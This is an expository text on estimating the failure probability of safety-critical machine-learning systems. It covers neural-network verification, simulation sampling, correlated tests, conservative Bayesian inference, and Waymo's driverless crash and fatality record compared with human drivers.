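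The same weighting applies to language models. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) groups the requests sent to a set of language-model agents by features such as task type and difficulty, and allows for uncertainty about how common each kind is. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user with nine requests like the first test for every one like the second would get about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

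### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once. An engineer specifies a region of inputs and a property of the output, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. The verifier may instead find a counterexample or run out of time.

A simple verifier calculates limits on each layer's output from limits on its input. These limits can be much too wide. Suppose part of a network subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from itself. The result is always 0, but a calculation that tracks only the limits gives a range from −1 to 1. If the verifier splits the input range into ten equal pieces, the calculated range narrows to between −0.1 and 0.1. Better verifiers calculate tighter limits and split the input range only where necessary, but the number of pieces can still grow very quickly.

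Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem. One network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but the properties to be proved concerned small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. Another benchmark used transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Its designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and these smaller networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The task was to prove that their answers would stay the same if each pixel changed by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

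A proof of this kind shows that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier answering "dog" to every image is perfectly robust.

### Proofs about an aircraft collision-avoidance system

The best-known networks in this field come from a proposed version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the original design stored its advice in tables that took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft electronics. Its developers found that 45 small networks could approximate the tables in about 3 megabytes.

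These networks suit verification because they take a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each, and output one of five instructions. One standard property is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network outputs an instruction to turn. But this property covers a single decision, so proving it doesn't establish that the turn is sharp enough or that the next decision, a second later, won't reverse it.

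*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined whole encounters instead. Bak and Tran generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every instruction, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks could receive only finitely many inputs. They defined a near-collision as a horizontal distance under 500 feet at the same altitude. Starting from every possible near-collision, they worked backwards one second at a time to see whether an encounter that began out of range could lead there.

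The search usually found such an encounter in under a minute, and replaying it without the rounding confirmed the near-collision. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear when the system ordered a turn that took it back into the other aircraft's path.

When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved that no near-collision would occur. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they again found a near-collision. The proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs as the proof assumes. A manufacturer could build such a system, and Bak and Tran suggest that doing so could make certification easier.

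A proof would still assume perfect sensors. If a radar measures the wrong distance, the network may give the correct response for that distance rather than the actual one. Proof is harder for camera networks because, without a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, engineers can only prove how the network behaves on images that differ slightly from those they already have.

### From a proof to a probability

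A proof can still reduce the estimated failure probability. In the three-cell example, a proof that the detector makes no mistakes at night would remove 0.000099 from the total. If proofs cover a share C of real use, the failure probability is at most 1 − C, even if the network fails on everything else. To support a bound of 10⁻³ this way, the proofs must cover at least 99.9% of use. For a bound of 10⁻⁹, they must cover all but a billionth of it, and the assessor must know the operational profile precisely enough to confirm that coverage.

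Sampling and proof can give very different impressions of the same network. Dong and colleagues tried to prove, for one image on each of their four networks, that no noise within the chosen limit would change the label. The verifier failed in all four cases. But for three of the networks, sampling put the misclassified share of the noisy versions below 10⁻¹⁸. An assessor who accepts only proof would give these networks no credit. Accepting the sampling estimate means assuming that every pattern of noise is equally likely.

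A proof may also not hold for the network in the product. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round each result, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect these rounding differences and behave differently on the deployed machine. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a trick by accident, so this matters most when the developer may have an incentive to cheat.

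Rounding makes results hard to judge even in the verification competition. Under its earlier rules, a counterexample could count if it satisfied the conditions within a small tolerance, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues report that under the 2026 rules a counterexample must satisfy the conditions exactly to overturn a proof, but results very close to the boundary may still depend on the software that runs the network.

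### Making rare failures common in simulation

Plain simulation, like plain testing, needs a great many runs to find rare failures. Bak and Tran simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained an average of 17 near-collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were converging vertically, the average was 0.07 per batch, or one in about 21 million. The system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those near-collisions, although the backward search had found a near-collision at 964. Bak and Tran drew speeds and directions evenly rather than as they occur in real traffic, so these frequencies are not accident rates.

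Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous cases more often and then correcting for it. If Q(x) is the real probability of situation x and G(x) is the probability that the simulator uses, each failure counts with a weight of Q(x)/G(x). The average still comes out right, because

p = Σ Q(x) r(x) = Σ G(x) [Q(x)/G(x)] r(x)

Suppose that another car cuts in sharply in one of every 100,000 motorway encounters, and that a driverless car crashes in a tenth of these cases and in no others. The crash probability is then 10⁻⁶ per encounter. Plain simulation needs about 100 million runs to estimate this with a relative standard error of 10%. If the simulator instead makes half of all encounters sharp cut-ins, each crash has a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. About 1,900 runs, including 95 crashes, then give the same precision, which reduces the number of runs by a factor of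 more than 50,000.

Such a large factor is possible only because the engineer already knows which conditions are dangerous. Suppose low sun also causes one crash per million ordinary encounters, which doubles the true rate. Only about 950 of the 1,900 runs are ordinary encounters, so the simulation has a 99.9% chance of missing this cause. Its estimate would still be 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 10%.

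Another technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, searches for failures in stages. The simulator runs a batch of cases, keeps the tenth that came closest to failure, runs variations of those, and again keeps the closest tenth. If it takes nine such stages to reach failure, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 runs per stage, this takes 9,000 runs instead of billions. Dong and colleagues used this method for their image networks, which let them report shares below 10⁻¹⁸. The method requires a good measure of how close each case came to failure, and it can miss a failure that has no near misses around it.

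### Errors in the simulator

No sampling method can correct a mistake in the simulator. If the simulated brakes work slightly too well, the simulated car might crash in 10% of sharp cut-ins when a real car would crash in 20%, and the estimated crash rate will be half the true one. More runs will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate. Similarly, if cut-ins are ten times as common as the engineer assumed, the crashes they cause will be ten times as common as estimated.

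Splitting the estimate this way makes it easier to check, because neither part requires 100 million encounters. About 900 staged cut-ins on a test track would be enough to measure the 10% crash share to within a tenth of its value, and road data can show how often cut-ins occur. The test track must still reproduce whatever causes the failures, which is difficult if they depend on lighting or on another driver's reaction. Dong and colleagues regard simulation as necessary, but say that developers who rely on it must justify its realism, cover enough scenarios, and run at least some tests in the real world.

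Engineers still need a simulator even when they have recordings from real roads. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a car's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. To find out which, an engineer has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation model.

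Records also need to distinguish between types of failure. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, two of them false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log gives only the total, the assessor has to guess how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such a log conservatively can still make a dangerously optimistic claim.

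### When test results are related

The confidence bound from a failure-free run assumes independent tests, which frames from the same video clip are not. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model to study the effect. Let p be the probability that any given test fails, and s the probability that a test fails if the previous one did. The chance of n tests without a failure is then

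(1 − p) × [1 − p(1 − s)/(1 − p)]ⁿ⁻¹

If s equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. A higher s means that failures come in clusters, with long runs of successes between them. For a system with p = 10⁻³, the formula gives the following chances of passing the 4,603 tests that would normally support a 99% confidence bound.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure (s) | Average length of a cluster | Chance of passing 4,603 tests |
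|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 95% |
| 1 | unlimited | 99.9% |

In the last row, the first test settles all the others, so additional tests provide no information.

An assessor usually doesn't know s. Salako and Zhao therefore assume the assessor has some prior belief that the tests are positively correlated, and calculate the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs, an approach called conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). In their examples, when assessors gave positive correlation a 5% chance, their confidence rose at first as failure-free tests accumulated, then peaked and fell towards zero. An assessor who assumed independence would have grown steadily more confident that the system was good.

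A long run of tests without failures has two possible explanations. The system may be good, with a small but non-zero probability p of failing each test, though it would then eventually fail if testing continued for long enough. Or the system may be bad and its tests may all have the same outcome, for example because they are all easy or because the program that checks the answers is broken. Such a system has a fixed chance of never failing, however many tests there are, so after a long enough run without failures, the second explanation becomes more likely.

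In a follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao calculate how large the effect can be. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who assumes independence can claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor starts with a 0.35% belief that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

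This result applies to a system that cannot be free of faults. If an assessor sees a 70% chance that a simple reactor protection system is perfect, and a 5% chance of positive correlation, confidence levels off at about 93% instead of falling towards zero. Salako and Zhao do not think this reasoning extends to driverless cars, because the cars' machine learning is imperfect and their task is complex. The same objection applies to most neural networks.

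A few failures during testing can increase confidence in a system. If a system fails once and then passes a long series of tests, this rules out the worst explanation for the passes, which is that every test must have the same outcome. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only with many more tests and a strong enough initial belief that the system is reliable.

These are worst-case figures because they put all of the assessor's doubt on the most damaging form of correlation. A developer who can rule that form out can justify a better bound. The developer could, for example, draw each test from a different place and day, or plant known failures to see whether the checking program catches them. The calculation shows that 100,000 successful tests cannot replace this work.

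### Standards for trained components

Standards bodies have begun to adapt their rules to components that learn from data. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. It rates each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and how easily a driver can control it. According to Salako and Muhammad, the rating determines how rigorous the development and checking must be. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a perception system cannot handle a scene. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI components and gives guidance on arguing that those components are safe.

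Outside the road vehicle sector, ISO/IEC TS 22440 accompanies the draft revision of IEC 61508. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to training data and the training process.

These documents mainly address how developers should build a trained component and what evidence they should collect. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a failure probability that every network must meet or a standard way to calculate one. A manufacturer can still include a numerical estimate in its safety argument but must defend both the method and the result. Dong and colleagues offer a template for this. It starts from a maximum failure probability derived from the needs of the whole system, and the developer must then show, with a stated level of confidence, that the network's failure probability is below that maximum.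 Each assumption behind the estimate, such as that the test data represent real use, becomes a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

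## What driverless cars' mileage shows

A fleet on public roads drives in real traffic, so its record doesn't depend on a simulator. But people drive a very long way between fatal crashes, and a driverless fleet has to drive at least as far before its death rate is informative. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated the distance required.

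In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial. The rule of three then implies that a driverless fleet must drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. When this estimate was made, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

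A fleet that does have deaths needs many more miles. If x people die, the 95% margin of error on the rate is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. To show that the cars are safer than people, let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ₁ the cars' lower one. The mileage needed is then

n = λ₁ [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance that a fleet no safer than human drivers passes the test. The 0.842 gives a safer fleet an 80% chance of passing. Detecting a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842, it takes 5 billion, but the safer fleet fails half the time.

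Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles.

| What the fleet must do, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate at the human level to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
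| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row depends heavily on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. For cars 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock put the total at 215 billion miles. Cars five times as safe as human drivers would need about 580 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet with the human death rate would have a 5% chance of two deaths or fewer, while the safer fleet would have an 87% chance.

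Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before release, developers could not show by test driving alone that their cars were safe enough. They recommended pilot studies and rules that change as evidence arrives. Companies have since released the cars and collected most of the miles with paying passengers.

### The record so far

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash record online. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from the 220.6 million it had reported through March. The company compares its crash count with the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

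| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but it is too far below the expected 58 to be explained by chance. If serious crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The evidence is weaker in the newer cities.

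| Area | Miles (millions) | Expected serious crashes | Waymo | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.08% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | Negligible |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo's page shows a 100% reduction for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. A fleet of average human drivers would have about a one-in-seven chance of the same result in Atlanta.

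### Building the human benchmark

The expected numbers come from police crash records and traffic counts for the counties where Waymo operates. The company counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo also weights each area by the share of its miles driven there.

Waymo also adjusts for unreported crashes. It has to report any crash in which someone claims an injury, but human drivers often don't call the police. A federal estimate is that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to match. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any under-reporting of those makes its record look worse by comparison.

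The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A driverless car that hits somebody else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crash rate with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

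The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, handled under-reporting differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would certainly or possibly have told the police about only 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

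The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The under-reporting correction explains a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis are busiest. San Francisco supplies more than half of the 58 serious crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. But if the San Francisco benchmark were half as high, the expected total would still be about 41, and Waymo's three serious crashes would be 93% fewer.

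A harsher check compares Waymo's rate for all the injury crashes it reports, 0.67 per million miles, with the 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers across all the cities. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, even though it includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported and the comparison doesn't adjust for where Waymo drives.

Insurance claims provide a third comparison, which doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo cites two studies that it conducted with Swiss Re, a reinsurance company. In the first, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. In the second, over 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared only with human drivers of cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years,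 so having newer cars explains little of its advantage.

None of this evidence is fully independent of Waymo, which worked on the Swiss Re studies. Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo's mileage figures and the operators' own crash reports. According to Quartz, critics have called for more independent evaluations. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that current federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

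Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because nobody inside can get hurt. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was empty. But airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, so empty cars can't be the main reason for the drop in injury crashes.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result, but a rough calculation is possible from the public record.

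Waymo's cars appear to have been involved in two fatal crashes by the end of June 2026. In January 2025, an SUV in San Francisco hit a line of cars at high speed, including an empty Waymo that had stopped at a red light. One person died, according to *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, from the newsletter Understanding AI. In September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing for a right turn when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The impact threw the rider in front of a second car, whose driver fled, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says*.

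Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash from 2021 to 2024. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* (2025) lists no death other than the one in San Francisco up to late August 2025. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and found no death other than the one in Tempe. Waymo's total for serious injury or death was three in both March and June 2026, which suggests that no new fatal crash occurred in between.

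At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 2.4 deaths over 220.6 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would have a 9% chance of occurring if the cars were only as safe as human drivers. The result for the actual death count and the newer mileage depends on what the assessor compares.

| Comparison over 271.3 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Chance of so few |
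|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths, at 1.09 per 100 million miles | 3.0 | 2 | 43% |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, at 2.2 per 100 million miles | 6.0 | 2 | 6% |
| Only deaths that the Waymo caused, at 1.09 per 100 million miles | 3.0 | 0 | 5% |

The first comparison is unfair to Waymo. When someone dies in a collision between two human drivers, the national rate counts one death and the miles of both cars. When someone dies in a collision between a Waymo and a human driver, Waymo's rate also counts one death, but only Waymo's miles.

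The second comparison corrects this by counting vehicles. Teoh and colleagues found that 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is the best of the three comparisons, although the rate doesn't account for which districts Waymo serves.

The third comparison leaves out both deaths because neither seems to have been the Waymo vehicle's fault. It assumes that one vehicle is to blame for each death in the national figure. This assumption favors Waymo, because pedestrians and road conditions cause some of those deaths. The comparison also relies on judgments of fault based partly on Waymo's own reports.

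The evidence therefore points towards fewer deaths than with human drivers but doesn't yet establish it at the usual 95% level. One more crash can change the result considerably. On 16 November 2026, a vehicle travelling at speed hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix, and the vehicle's driver went to hospital in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Waymo (2026) put its mileage at more than 4 million miles a week in June, so the fleet had probably driven about 350 million miles by the time of the crash. If there were no other fatal crashes after June, a total of two would have about a 2% chance at the human rate, and a total of three would have a 5% chance.

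The large reduction in serious injuries doesn't settle the question either. Among human drivers, roughly one in ten crashes with a serious injury or worse is fatal. By Waymo's definition, its three serious crashes should include both of its fatal ones. Three crashes are too few to show that a larger share of Waymo's serious crashes are fatal, but this is plausible. Even a driverless car careful enough to avoid causing crashes can do little about an SUV that hits it at high speed while it waits at a red light.

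### Which system, on which roads

The 271.3 million miles include every software version since the service began. Waymo combines the versions because smaller groups would give weaker statistics. The result is an average over many versions, most of which are no longer in use, and a separate argument is needed to show how far it applies to the next one.

The most recent quarter offers a partial check. Between March and June 2026, the number of serious crashes expected of human drivers over the same mileage rose from about 50 to 58, while Waymo's count stayed at three. If Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers, the chance of no new serious crashes would be about 1 in 3,000. The count could still rise, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report. Three months is far too short to compare deaths. Over the quarter's 51 million miles, human drivers would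 be expected to have about 1.1 vehicles in fatal crashes, and would have none about a third of the time.

The record also covers a limited range of driving conditions. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the figures provide little evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter. The comparison excludes freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes took place in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied.

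The comparison also misses some harm because Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car. In October 2025, a routing error near the Golden Gate Bridge sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count against it. The human benchmark leaves out such crashes too, but a driverless car that often stops in dangerous places could cause more of them than a person would. Understanding AI reviewed serious Waymo crashes and found that nearly all of Waymo's possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

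### Safer than which driver?

The average human driving record includes drunk drivers, and in the figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, 41% of fatal crashes involved alcohol. If drunk drivers account for very few of the miles driven, excluding those crashes would lower the death rate from 1.09 to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need to drive 466 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it matched the remaining drivers. This is a rough estimate, because alcohol didn't cause every crash in which it was present.

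Nobody knows exactly how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate directly and uses simulation instead. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a human driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions are useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but they can't reveal new kinds that the software might cause.

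The right comparison depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should compare them with the drivers they would replace, including drunk drivers. A sober passenger who would otherwise drive home needs a stricter comparison, with sober drivers. The fatality rate for human driving also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles.

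### Rare crashes with many victims

In a crash rate, a crash that kills one person counts the same as one that kills thirty. Suppose a fault in a driverless fleet causes an average of one crash per billion miles, and each kills 30 people. The fault would add 3 deaths per 100 million miles, almost three times the total death rate for human drivers. Yet the fleet would have a 76% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without such a crash.

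Simultaneous failures are a greater concern for driverless cars than for human drivers because the cars share software. A bad update or a failed server could affect a whole fleet at once. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese operator Apollo Go suddenly stopped across Wuhan, including on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. The usual confidence bounds don't cover this kind of failure because they assume that crashes are independent. To rule it out, an operator needs evidence about the shared systems, such as tests of what the cars do when they lose their connection.

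### When the average is good but a hazard remains

Even a reliable average may not reveal a hazard that the operator ought to fix. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars, despite the fleet's good record elsewhere, because on higher-speed roads they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they could not safely cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, states that entering such a lane could make the car lose control. All the affected cars had already received an interim fix.

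Suppose a fault like this would cause one death every two billion miles. It would add 0.05 deaths per 100 million miles, less than 5% of the human rate, and nobody could detect it in the average. At 4 million miles a week, it would kill someone about once every ten years. If a software update can remove the fault cheaply, the risk is not as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), however well the fleet compares with human drivers. However, *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some problems continued after Waymo updated its software.

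An average can also hide differences between groups of people. Teoh and colleagues found 68% fewer crashes overall, but Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate. That estimate came from only three crashes, and its confidence interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher, so neither it nor the overall figure showed whether the cars made cycling safer. Waymo's later data are much more reassuring, with nine cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

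Regulators therefore investigate individual cases as well as rates. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation within the month (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Waymo says that its car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, faster than a person could have done. That claim is about the car's reaction, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time. Comparing average crash rates can't show whether a careful driver would have done so.

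Waymo argues in a separate safety case before each release that its cars are safe enough. It uses its crash statistics afterwards to check whether that process worked, not as the proof itself. The company also cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This is a good argument for keeping a safer fleet on the road while engineers work on its remaining faults, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault that they could fix.

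## Combining prior belief with operating experience

Kalra and Paddock's calculation of 275 million miles leaves out what engineers know before a car reaches public roads, which may include simulation results, proofs about parts of the software and the record of earlier products. Bayes' theorem can combine this knowledge with the driving record, but it requires a prior that covers every possible failure rate. The prior's exact shape hardly matters if the system has failed many times, because the data outweigh the prior, but it can determine the answer if the system has failed rarely or never.

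### The danger in an ordinary prior

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system's failure probability is no higher than 10⁻⁴ per demand, and wants to claim that it is no higher than 10⁻³. The system then handles 1,000 demands without a failure. To use Bayes' theorem, the assessor also has to decide how to spread the other 10% of belief over failure probabilities above 10⁻⁴. In both rows below, the 90% is all at exactly 10⁻⁴.

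| Where the other 10% goes | Expected failure probability before the test | Doubt about the 10⁻³ claim after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 10⁻⁴ and 1 | 5% | 0.005% |
| Just above 10⁻³ | 0.02% | 4.3% |

Spreading the prior doubt evenly over failure probabilities above 10⁻³ looks more pessimistic before the test than concentrating it just above 10⁻³, but it leaves almost a thousand times less doubt after 1,000 successes. Most of the bad systems it allows for fail so often that a few dozen demands would expose them, whereas a system just above 10⁻³ has a 37% chance of passing the whole test. The assessor had no evidence for either choice.

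Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that an even spread is deceptive for this reason. They also doubt that experts can supply a better prior from judgement. People learn to judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon see the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but a software assessor sees few products and seldom learns their true failure probabilities.

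Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the worst-case method that Salako and Zhao used for correlated tests, requires only beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as the 90% above. In this example, the least favourable prior consistent with that belief is the one in the second row, because among bad systems, those just above 10⁻³ are the most likely to pass. CBI is related to robust Bayesian analysis, which Salako and Zhao describe as the study of how sensitive a conclusion is to its inputs.

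### From a confident belief to a safe number

An early CBI result came out of the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that the main protection system was originally required to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough. At one stage the argument seemed to be that people were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, so 10⁻³ was conservative enough to treat as true.

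Bishop and colleagues worked out when this reasoning is valid. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y, and can say nothing more. In the worst case, the system's failure probability is y if the belief is right, and the system fails on every demand if it is wrong. The chance that the next demand fails is then

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

To guarantee 10⁻³ from a belief about 10⁻⁴, the doubt x can be no more than about 0.0009, so the assessor must be 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. That is far more than "reasonably confident". With 99% confidence, the guaranteed figure is only about 10⁻², ten times too high. A more ambitious belief doesn't help, because the result can never be lower than x. Someone who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a billion demands can still guarantee only about one failure in a hundred.

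Even a short test greatly lowers the guaranteed figure, because a system that always fails cannot pass the test. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The guaranteed figure falls from 0.0105 before testing to 0.000573 after 50 demands without a failure. Further successes bring it closer to 0.0005 but never below, because the assessor has stated no belief about smaller values.

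### The theorem applied to driverless cars

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended CBI to driverless cars. Its theorem takes three inputs from the assessor. The first is the engineering goal ε, the death rate per mile that the developers aimed for. The second is θ, the assessor's confidence before road testing that the car meets this goal. The third is the best achievable death rate, which is above zero because tyres burst and engines fail even when the software is perfect.

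In the main example, the goal is for the car to be 100 times safer than human drivers, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. The best achievable rate is 10⁻¹⁵. The assessor wants to claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, so the claimed limit p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the least favourable prior has only two possible values. If nobody has died, it puts the whole of θ at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the rest just above p, the best rate that still breaks the claim. These two values are as hard as possible to tell apart by driving. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

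θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives, very nearly,

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

The 19 is the odds for 95% confidence. With θ at 90%, the logarithm is 0.747, and dividing by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles. With θ at 10%, the logarithm is 5.14, which gives 476 million miles. The other rows below use the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Miles without a death needed to claim human-level safety |
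|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

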